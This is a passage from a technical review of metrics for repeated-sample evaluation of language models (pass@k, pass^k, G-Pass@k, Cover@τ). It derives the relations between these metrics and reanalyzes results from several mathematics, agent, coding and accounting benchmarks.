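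G-Pass@k and Cover@τ can produce the same number in practice. When k equals n, there is only one group, so the G-Pass@k estimate for a problem is 1 if c/n is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Dragoi and colleagues estimate Cover@τ the same way. At τ = 1, the result averaged over problems is the share solved on every run, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses as its direct measure of reliability.

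### What happens as k grows

For a problem the model solves only some of the time, pass@k rises towards 1 as k grows, while pass^k falls towards 0 because each extra attempt is another chance to fail. Pass@1 and Cover@τ don't depend on k.

G-Pass@k at a threshold between these extremes can move either way. As k grows, the share of correct samples settles near p, so the chance of reaching the threshold goes to 1 if p is above τ and to 0 if p is below it. These are the values that Cover@τ assigns. For τ = 0.75, the exact formula gives:

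| Success rate p | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 1,000 | Counts towards Cover@0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 82% | 80% | 87% | over 99.9% | yes |
| 0.75 | 74% | 63% | 57% | 52% | yes |
| 0.70 | 65% | 45% | 23% | under 0.1% | no |

The middle row, where p equals τ, is the exception. Its G-Pass@k approaches one half as k grows, while Cover@τ counts the problem in full. All three rows start high because a group of samples that lands exactly on the threshold passes, and exact hits are common when k is small. As k grows, exact hits become rarer, which lowers the score, and the share of correct samples settles near p, which raises the score in the top row. That row dips before it rises because the loss of exact hits initially has the larger effect. A benchmark includes problems above and below the threshold, so its average G-Pass@k can rise or fall with k.

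Rounding also causes jumps. For p = 0.8 and τ = 0.75, G-Pass@k is 80% at k = 1, 64% at k = 2, 51% at k = 3 and 82% at k = 4, because the model must get every answer right for the first three values of k but only three out of four at k = 4. Comparisons across k are safer when τk is always a whole number, as it is for the quarter-step thresholds and the values k = 4, 8 and 16 that Liu and colleagues used. On 134 of the hardest MATH problems, they found that these three values of k gave consistent results and that larger ones separated strong models better. Larger values may do so because they turn a small difference in p into a large difference in score, as the table shows.

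### Choosing τ

Liu and colleagues describe a low τ as a measure of a model's potential and a high τ as a measure of its stability. Their main results use τ values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their full tables add 0.25. Dragoi and colleagues report results at τ = 0.2 and 0.8.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model must be right at least as often as it is wrong. Dragoi and colleagues treat this as equivalent to guaranteeing that a majority vote finds the correct answer, although a tie meets the threshold without winning a majority. A threshold of 1 suits work like customer service, in which every failure harms someone. A threshold of 0.75 lies between the other two and has no comparable use of its own.

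The strictness of G-Pass@k depends on k as well as the threshold τ. At τ = 1, a problem needs a success rate of 79% to have an even chance of passing at k = 3, but 96% at k = 16. Two papers that both report "all attempts correct" may therefore set very different standards. Cover@τ at τ = 1 is stricter still, since it requires a success rate of exactly 100%. No finite number of samples can confirm that. For example, a problem with a 95% success rate has a 44% chance of producing 16 correct samples out of 16.

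High thresholds also magnify the effect of grading errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. In a check on 300 answers from each of five models, it agreed with GPT-4o between 94% and 98.7% of the time. If a judge rejected 5% of correct answers at random, a model that always answered correctly would score only 44% on G-Pass@16 at τ = 1, but almost 100% at τ = 0.5.

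A single threshold can mislead. Model A from the first section, with a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, has a Cover@τ of 100% at τ = 0.5 and 0% at τ = 0.51. Averaging over thresholds, as mG-Pass@k does, reduces this sensitivity, but its lower limit of one half is also arbitrary. At large k, a problem with a success rate of 0.4 adds almost nothing to mG-Pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues avoid these choices by plotting the whole curve of Cover@τ against τ.

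Someone who needs a few thresholds can at least choose them before seeing the results. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) did this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, which studies whether copies of one model, trained with different random seeds, become good at different problems. They fixed τ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before scoring their test set. They also explain how the number of samples limits which thresholds are meaningful. With 16 samples, τ = 0.2 equals 3.2 correct samples, so a problem needs four, and the effective threshold is 25%. At τ = 0.05, one correct sample is enough, so the score is the share of problems solved at least once.

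### How many samples, and with what settings

Liu and colleagues recommend drawing at least three times as many samples as k. They tested G-Pass@16 with n from 16 to 240 on two open mathematics models, using LiveMathBench, their own set of 238 questions in English and Chinese from recent contests and exams. The scores fluctuated when n was small and settled as it grew. This rule of thumb comes from two models and one benchmark, but it fits the advice to draw two to four times the largest k for pass@k. The arithmetic also supports it. For a problem with a success rate of 95%, the standard deviation of the estimated pass^16 is about 50 points with 16 samples and 25 points with 48. However, a fixed multiple of k doesn't account for the size of the benchmark. One with only 30 problems needs more samples per problem than one with 500 to reach the same precision.

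Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples per problem from each of eleven model setups on four mathematics contests, then checked how many samples each measure needed to recover the final ranking of the models. Pass^k, G-Pass@k at τ = 0.5 and mG-Pass@k all needed more than average accuracy did. However, the final ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 samples, so for a user who cares about consistency, a different order under pass^k may be the right one.

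Liu and colleagues also varied the sampling settings temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time. Top-k limits each draw to the k most likely tokens, and this k is different from the one in G-Pass@k. Most models' scores changed little at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, but two Qwen2.5-Math models were unusually sensitive to high temperatures. Top-k had almost no effect. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview was especially steady, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought gives a model the chance to correct errors that random sampling introduces.

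Their conclusion that G-Pass@k is robust to sampling settings is better read as a finding about the models. G-Pass@k depends on a model only through its success rates, so a new temperature changes the score when it changes those rates and not otherwise. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers report the temperature and top-p along with k, τ and n.

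## Why coverage and consistency come apart, and by how much

All of these measures can be calculated from a model's success rate on each problem. Pass@1 depends only on the average of these rates, while the other measures also depend on how far the rates spread around that average. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in coverage (how many problems they solve at least occasionally) and consistency (how reliably they solve the same problem again).

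Models A and B from the first section make the difference as large as possible. A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, while B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | 59.8% | 50% |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.75 | 3.8% | 50% |
| mG-Pass@16 | 9.8% | 50% |

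B scores 50% in every row because its result on a given problem is the same on every attempt. A gets at least one of eight attempts right with probability 255/256 and all eight right with probability 1/256. In the G-Pass rows, A makes sixteen attempts, which can produce 65,536 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. At least eight answers are right in 39,203 of these patterns, and at least twelve are right in 2,517.

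A and B also mark the limits of what is possible. For any model with a pass@1 of m,

$$m \le \text{pass@}k \le 1-(1-m)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad m^k \le \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \le m$$

For a given accuracy, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when a model, like A, has the same success rate on every problem. The reverse is true when every rate is 0 or 1, as with B. At 50% accuracy and k = 20, pass@20 can range from 50% to almost 100%, and pass^20 from almost 0% to 50%.

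### An exact trade-off at two samples

At k = 2 the connection between the two ends is exact. For a problem with success rate p, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 2p − p², and both succeed with probability p². Adding the two cancels the p² terms and leaves 2p. Averaging over all problems gives

$$\text{pass@}2 + \text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = 2\times\text{pass@}1$$

If two models have the same accuracy, the one with the higher pass@2 must have the lower pass^2, by exactly the same amount.

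The variance V of the success rates, the usual statistical measure of spread, sets the size of the trade. The average of p² over all problems equals the square of the average plus the variance, so a model with a pass@1 of m has

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = m^2 + V \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass@}2 = 2m - m^2 - V$$

A has no variance, so its pass@2 is 75% and its pass^2 is 25%. B has a variance of 0.25, the largest possible, and both its scores are 50%. The identity also holds exactly for the unbiased estimates from n samples, so it is a quick way to check any table that includes all three numbers.

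From k = 3 on, the trade-off between pass@k and pass^k is no longer strict, and one of two models with equal pass@1 can lead on both. Suppose that, on five problems, model C has a success rate of 0.4 on four and 0.9 on the fifth, and model D has 0.6 on four and 0.1 on the fifth. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@2 of 71% and a pass^2 of 29%. At k = 3, C leads on both measures, with a pass@3 of 82.7% against 80.3% and a pass^3 of 19.7% against 17.3%. Most of C's pass^3 comes from the problem it solves 90% of the time, and the problem D solves only 10% of the time lowers D's pass@3.

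A weaker rule holds for every k above 1. If a model gets better at a problem it already does well on and worse, by the same amount, at one it does badly on, its accuracy stays the same, but its pass@k falls and its pass^k rises. This happens because pass@k is a concave function of p and pass^k is a convex one. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between success rates in this way, which is part of a dispute covered in a later section.

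### One curve behind all the measures

Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, draws a falling curve as τ goes from 0 to 1. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the heights of that curve. They start with a single problem. The function 1 − (1 − τ)^k is 0 at τ = 0 and has slope k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so its value at p is the area under the slope from 0 to p:

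$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

Only thresholds up to p contribute to this area. In the average over all problems, each threshold τ therefore counts for just those problems whose success rate is at least τ, and their share is Cover@τ:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau$$

The same steps work for p^k, whose slope is kτ^(k−1):

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \int_0^1 k\tau^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau$$

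At k = 1 both weights equal 1 for every τ, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At larger k the weights concentrate at opposite ends of the threshold range. Half of the weight lies below 8.3% for pass@8 and above 91.7% for pass^8. For both measures, only a tenth lies between 25% and 75%.

The weights can also be understood without calculus. A computer could simulate each attempt by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting the attempt as correct if the number is at most p. At least one of k attempts is correct exactly when the smallest of the k numbers is at most p, and all k are correct exactly when the largest is at most p. The weight for pass@k is the probability distribution of the smallest number, and the weight for pass^k is that of the largest.

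G-Pass@k fits the same picture. At least m of k attempts are correct when the m-th smallest number is no larger than p, and the weight is then

$$m\binom{k}{m}\,\tau^{m-1}(1-\tau)^{k-m}$$

This gives the pass@k weight at m = 1 and the pass^k weight at m = k. For G-Pass@16 at a threshold of 0.75, where m = 12, the weight peaks at τ = 73%. G-Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve, with most of the weight near its own threshold, and the weight concentrates in a narrower range as k grows.

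Model A's curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to zero, while B's is flat at 50%. The areas under the two curves are equal, and the curves cross at τ = 0.5. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that if one model's curve is nowhere below another's, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. By the mirror formula, the same is true of pass^k. So if one model leads on pass@k and another leads on pass^k, their curves must cross. A model's pass@k can be at least as high as another's at every k even if its curve is lower at some thresholds. This is true of A, whose curve is below B's at every threshold above 0.5, and you can't see this from pass@k alone.

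Someone who knew pass@k exactly at every k could reconstruct the whole curve. Pass@1 gives the average of p, pass@2 then gives the average of p², pass@3 the average of p³, and so on. A classical theorem of probability states that all these averages together determine how the rates are distributed between 0 and 1. For a benchmark of T problems, the first T values are enough. Pass^k also follows from the pass@k values:

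$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(-1)^{j+1}\binom{k}{j}\,\text{pass@}j$$

For k = 2 this is the identity above. For large k it is useless in practice because the coefficients are enormous. At k = 20 the coefficient of pass@10 is 184,756, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in pass@10 would change the computed pass^20 by more than 1,800 percentage points.

Most papers report one or two values, which many different curves can share. Models C and D, for example, have the same pass@1 and pass@2 but differ from k = 3 on. It would be more useful to publish how many problems had 0, 1, 2, ..., n correct samples. Anyone could then compute every measure in this family for any k up to n.

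### A first large measurement, on mathematics

Liu and colleagues made the first large measurement of the gap between coverage and consistency, on models from 2024 and early 2025. They used LiveMathBench, which has 119 problems, each in two languages, for a total of 238 questions. The problems come from four sources: 46 from the American Mathematics Competition, 44 from mock versions of China's college entrance exam, 18 from the Chinese national olympiad and 11 from the Putnam competition for university students. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that a model could not pick one at random. They drew 48 samples per question at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.8 to compute G-Pass@16, and generated one greedy answer per question for comparison.

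| Model | Greedy | Pass@16 | G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 84.7%* | 94.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1%* | 89.5% | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 89.0% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7% | 69.6% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 70.8% | 41.9% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
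| Mistral-Large | 41.6% | 47.3% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.0% | 53.3% | 18.2% | 11.3% | 4.5% |

\* Average of 20 sampled answers, because these models offer no temperature setting.

The top four models in the table are reasoning models. DeepSeek R1 was the most consistent, getting all sixteen answers right 69.5% of the time, against a greedy accuracy of 81.1%. For o1-mini, the figures were 48.3% and 74.1%.

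GPT-4o and Mistral-Large are close to real examples of A and B. GPT-4o leads by 3 points on greedy accuracy and by more than 23 on pass@16, but trails by almost 11 at τ = 1. Their curves cross between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75. Mistral-Large's scores barely change between pass@16 and τ = 1, so it mostly solves a problem in all of its samples or in none. Among the top models in the table, o3-mini scores higher than R1 on pass@16 but lower at τ = 1.

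Liu and colleagues conclude that models are severely unstable in a way that greedy accuracy doesn't show. They report drops of more than 50% in many cases and up to 90% in the worst, and say that scores fall even when only half of the sixteen answers have to be right. Their tables support a milder version of these claims.

One problem is the starting point. Greedy accuracy and G-Pass@16 describe two different ways of generating text, so the gap between them mixes two effects: switching from greedy decoding to sampling, and requiring sixteen successes instead of one. The published scores make it possible to separate the two. The average number of correct answers in sixteen equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to sixteen. So the average of G-Pass@16 over the thresholds 1/16, 2/16, …, 1 is exactly the sampled pass@1. Liu and colleagues give enough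 of these values to locate the average within a few points:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, had a greedy accuracy of 67.7% but a sampled accuracy of 77–78%. Greedy decoding understated this model by about ten points, and its score at τ = 0.5 is 81.2%, far above the greedy figure.
- Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct had a greedy accuracy of 57.6% but a sampled accuracy of only 50–54%. Its score at τ = 1 is 27.9%, about 30 points below greedy, and at least four of those points come from the switch to sampling.
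- For o1-mini the method gives 72.5–74.6%. The average of 20 samples that the paper reports, 74.1%, falls inside this range.

In the paper's own results, R1, o1-mini, o3-mini and QwQ all score higher at τ = 0.5 than on the accuracy in the first column, so the claim that every class of model loses accuracy at that threshold is also wrong. A problem with a success rate of 80% adds 0.8 to accuracy but almost 1 to G-Pass@16 at τ = 0.5, so a model that is right more often than wrong on most problems gains from that threshold.

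Greedy decoding can also raise or lower consistency, depending on the model, and the direction is hard to guess beforehand. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested three small agents that operate a desktop computer. Each attempted the same tasks three times with ordinary sampling and three times at temperature 0, using arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. Temperature 0 raised the share of tasks solved all three times from 12.5% to 18.0% for the OpenCUA agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent built on a small Qwen model.

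The other problem is that relative drops look large whenever scores are low. Llama-3.1-8B falls from 24.0% to 4.5% and QwQ from 72.7% to 40.1%, so Llama loses more in relative terms (81% against 45%) but less in points (19.5 against almost 33). A fairer measure is the score at τ = 1 divided by pass@16, which is the chance that all sixteen answers are right when at least one is. This is 76% for R1, 70% for Mistral-Large, 69% for o3-mini, 45% for QwQ, 31% for GPT-4o and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure Mistral-Large was about as consistent as o3-mini, though it was only half as accurate.

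#### Easy questions and hard ones

Liu and colleagues also compared college entrance questions with Putnam competition questions. On the 88 entrance-exam questions, QwQ had a pass@16 of 92.3%, a greedy accuracy of 86.4% and a score of 55.0% at τ = 1. On the 22 Putnam questions, its pass@16 was almost the same, at 88.4%, but its greedy accuracy was only 27.3% and its score at τ = 1 was 11.7%. Llama-3.3-70B had a pass@16 of 42.1% on the Putnam questions and almost never got all sixteen answers right.

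They suspect that models learn superficial patterns, which raise pass@k without improving real reasoning. But low success rates alone would produce the same numbers. A problem with a 30% success rate has a pass@16 of 99.7% and a pass^16 of nearly zero, whether the successes come from patterns or from sound arguments that the model completes only some of the time. The Putnam figures are also fragile because they cover only 11 distinct problems, each in two languages, so a single answer changes greedy accuracy by 4.5 points.

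The gaps are similar on a separate hard set of 45 LiveMathBench questions on which QwQ and o1-mini had done badly. On these, o1-mini has a pass@16 of 68.3% but scores 0.5% at τ = 1, while R1 drops from 71.5% to 9.8%. The comparison between o1-mini and R1 is unfair because o1-mini's failures were used to choose the questions. R1's gap is better evidence, since R1 was not used to choose the questions and still rarely solves one sixteen times in a row.

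#### Training on the test

To find out whether ordinary training improves consistency, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 200,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. They then repeated the training with the test data mixed in 6, 8, 10 or 16 times to imitate contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Greedy accuracy rose with more repetition. The gap between greedy accuracy and G-Pass@16 at τ = 1 was 5 points without contamination and 22, 20, 18 and 26 points with it.

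A contaminated model can look much better on a single greedy run than on sixteen samples, so a large gap between the two scores might be a warning sign. Part of the widening is automatic, however. A model with a greedy accuracy of 15% can't score more than 15 points lower at τ = 1, so any training that raises a low score makes room for a larger gap. Liu and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, does little for stability, but they tested this by having one small model memorize a test, which is an odd stand-in for that kind of training.

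#### Does a bigger model help?

They also conclude that larger models are not clearly more stable. They report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 72-billion-parameter version score within two points of each other on greedy accuracy and mG-Pass@16 on every benchmark. This is correct for LiveMathBench (38.1% against 37.8% on mG-Pass@16), but on a set of 45 AIME questions their table gives 3.7% for the smaller model and 11.7% for the larger. They point out that the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large did worse than Qwen2.5-72B, but the two come from different companies and were trained differently, and Mistral-Large scored higher at τ = 1.

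The paper includes but doesn't discuss its cleanest test of model size. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of different sizes on R1's answers. Their LiveMathBench scores at τ = 1 are 25.6% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48.4% with 7 billion, 51.6% with 14 billion and 54.5% with 32 billion. The score rose with each increase in size, but by less each time.

They attribute the higher scores of reasoning models to backtracking, in which a model notices and corrects errors midway. To test whether length alone could explain the scores, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solve each problem several times, either separately with a majority vote at the end or one after another with a prompt such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate the solution steps" in between. Both methods helped somewhat, but neither came near QwQ at an equal number of tokens. This is good evidence that length alone isn't enough, but it doesn't isolate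 backtracking, since QwQ's training also differed in other ways. QwQ's advantage was mostly in accuracy rather than consistency. When at least one of its sixteen answers was right, all of them were right 45% of the time, against 40% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

### Both ends on benchmarks from 2026

Several agent benchmarks from 2026 report both pass@k and pass^k for much newer models. Thinkingbox-Bench has the largest set of repeated runs. Its 507 business tasks include changing a hotel booking, handling an insurance claim and granting an employee access to a program. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on every task. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

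GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, have almost the same accuracy, 58.3% and 57.4%. Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at 231 tasks, failed every attempt at 147 and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 always succeeded on 68, always failed on 31 and had mixed results on the other 408. Because Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, its pass@20 is 93.9%, the highest of all 18 models, while Astra's is 71.0%. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.9% for Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

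Those pass^20 figures need a correction, because Li and colleagues calculated them as (c/20)^20 instead of using the unbiased estimator. They did this because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, so it doesn't distinguish between weak models. But their method introduces the upward bias described in the previous section. For example, a task with 19 successes out of 20 scores 0.36 instead of 0. Since k equals n here, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, which is easy to calculate from their table of counts.

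| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 as printed | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Pass^20, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 45.6% |
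| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 | 13.8% |

The bias is largest for models with many tasks that they solve on almost every attempt. It raises GPT-5.4's score by more than five points and Astra's by just over one. It also puts Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the printed column, while the unbiased column has Kimi-K3 slightly behind. Claude Opus 5's printed score exactly matches its count of 241 out of 507. If Li and colleagues had used their stated formula for it, a single task with 17 successes would have changed the last digit they print. The table therefore seems to mix two estimators, which raises the other models' scores relative to Claude Opus 5's.

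None of this changes the main finding. At an accuracy of about 58%, pass^20 can be anything from almost 0% to 58%, and Astra is near the top of that range while Kimi-K3 is in its lower quarter. The small Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude Opus 5 by ten points on pass@20, but its pass^20 is less than a sixth as high. Like B, Astra suits a company that lets an agent act without review, while Kimi-K3, like A, suits one that can check each result and undo the failures.

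Why the two models differ so much is an open question. Astra may interpret a company's rules the same way each time, which would make it always right or always wrong on a given task. Li and colleagues accept only one final database state per task, so an agent that consistently reads the rules differently would fail all 20 attempts.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the tasks rather than the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports that an agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% on OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks. When the researchers rewrote vague instructions to spell out what counts as success, the share of tasks this agent solved in all three of three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and its accuracy on single attempts rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. The rewriting drew on the grading program, so the new instructions contained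 hints that a real user might not think to give. Still, the gains suggest that an agent's attempts at a vague task differ partly because the instructions leave unclear what the user wants.

Coding shows a similar gap at a much smaller k. On the 284 tasks of *SWE Atlas*, which involve explaining, testing and reorganizing existing code, GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 had 41.9% and 29.2%. Across all the setups, pass^3 was 24% to 61% lower than pass@1, and the relative drop was usually larger for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@1 (31.6% against 34.9%) but 8.5 points behind on pass^3 (14.4% against 22.9%).

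The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% on pass@1 in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and 38.0% in a minimal setup that only lets it run commands. Its pass^3 was nearly the same in both, at 29.2% and 28.9%. Codex seems to have helped mainly on tasks that GPT-5.4 solves some of the time. Pass^3 is much easier to meet than pass^20, so these figures aren't comparable to those from Thinkingbox-Bench.

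The lowest scores are on accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 bookkeeping tasks. An attempt passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 13.7 on average.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
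| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The other five models all have a pass^8 of zero. Each measure has a different leader, and Benchek and colleagues remark on the changed order, but the differences are too small to mean much. A pass^8 of 2.6% is about four tasks, compared with three for Claude Fable 5, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.6–5.2% and 0–4.4%) overlap almost completely.

For the five models with no successes, the published interval is 0% to 0% only because the method resamples the observed tasks, all of which were failures. But zero successes on 160 tasks are compatible with a true share of up to about 2%.

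The low scores also don't show how well models do accounting work in general. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that models did too well on them, and kept only the simulated companies with the hardest tasks.

Strict thresholds magnify grading errors, so these errors probably lower pass^8 further, especially on tasks with long checklists. A language model checks each item, and in a comparison with human experts it recognized 97.4% of the items that an answer had met. If its mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 items would pass only about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass about 5% of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since the judge tends to misread the same item in the same way, but pass^8 on this benchmark still partly measures the judge's consistency.

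## How pass@k grows with the number of samples

If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so every extra sample multiplies that chance by 1 − p. At p = 0.27, it is below 1% after 15 samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gets 27% of its samples right on a set of 128 MATH problems, but 17% of those problems remain unsolved after 100 samples each, and almost 7% after 1,000.

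A benchmark's failure rate (1 minus pass@k) shrinks much more slowly than the formula for one problem implies. In many measurements it falls roughly as a power of k, so every tenfold increase in k divides the failure rate by about the same number.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, established this pattern and generated the samples behind the Llama figures. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 140 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests, and the 130 problems in MiniF2F-MATH, which are MATH problems restated in the formal language Lean, where a proof checker verifies each attempt. They also tested an agent on real bug reports from open-source software, using SWE-bench Lite, but stopped at 250 attempts per problem because each attempt is a long exchange with software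 tools.

| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@k at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 27% | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MATH | 48% | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |

The Llama rows come from *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which reanalyzes the same samples. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, succeeds on about one MATH attempt in 370, yet it solved more than half of the problems at least once. The two Llama models differ by 21 points on pass@1, but each solved 126 of the 128 problems. The one clear exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests. None of its eight models solved any problem in 10,000 tries, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in the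 training data.

As on HARP, most of the gain is lost when no verifier is available. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the smaller Llama's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but majority voting and two methods based on a scoring model improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that, written with positive constants a and b, is

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp\left(-a\,k^{-b}\right)$$

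The exponent a·k^(−b) is the negative natural logarithm of pass@k. When pass@k is close to 1, this nearly equals the failure rate (0.051 against 0.05 at a pass@k of 95%), so under the formula the failure rate is approximately a power of k. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have nearly the same curve, shifted sideways when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If one model needs ten times as many samples to get from 20% to 40%, the others in its family also need about ten times as many.

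The fit is useful but rough. For Pythia-160M on MATH, the fitted constants a = 6.591 and b = 0.280 give 0.14% at k = 1 and 61% at k = 10,000, where the measured values are 0.27% and 57%. The formula is fairly close across four orders of magnitude, but at k = 1 it predicts only about half the measured value. Brown and colleagues say that the curves for MiniF2F-MATH depart from it most. Even Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH doesn't follow a single power law. Its failure rate drops by a factor of 2.5 between 100 and 1,000 samples and by a factor of 4.3 between 1,000 and 10,000.

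### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examines the Pythia models' samples on MATH. On each problem, the chance that every sample fails falls exponentially with the number of samples, as expected. Only the average over problems follows a power law, so the power law must come from how success rates differ between problems.

For small p, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−pk). It stays near 1 while k is well below 1/p and falls towards 0 once k is well above it. After 1,000 samples, a problem with a 5% success rate has almost certainly been solved, while one with a 0.01% success rate has only about a 10% chance of having been solved. The problems still unsolved after k samples are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the failure rate depends on how many such problems the benchmark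 contains.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If the success rates p of a benchmark's problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, pass@k is 50% at k = 1, 90% at k = 9 and 99% at k = 99. If every problem has p = 0.5, pass@1 is also 50%, but pass@9 is 99.8%. With the even spread, the 3% of problems with success rates below 3% account for 95% of the failures at k = 99. If the success rates were spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 instead, the failure rate at k = 99 would be about three in ten million rather than one in a hundred.

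How fast the failure rate falls at large k depends on the density of problems with success rates p near zero. If that density is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate at large k is proportional to k^(−b). The paper proves this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in k implies a density of this shape. The share of problems with p below 1/k is the area under the density between 0 and 1/k, which is proportional to (1/k)^b. With b = 1 the density is flat near zero, as in the even spread. With b below 1 it rises steeply as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are common and the failure rate falls slowly.

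The beta distribution is a flexible family that covers these cases. Its density is

$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over it gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

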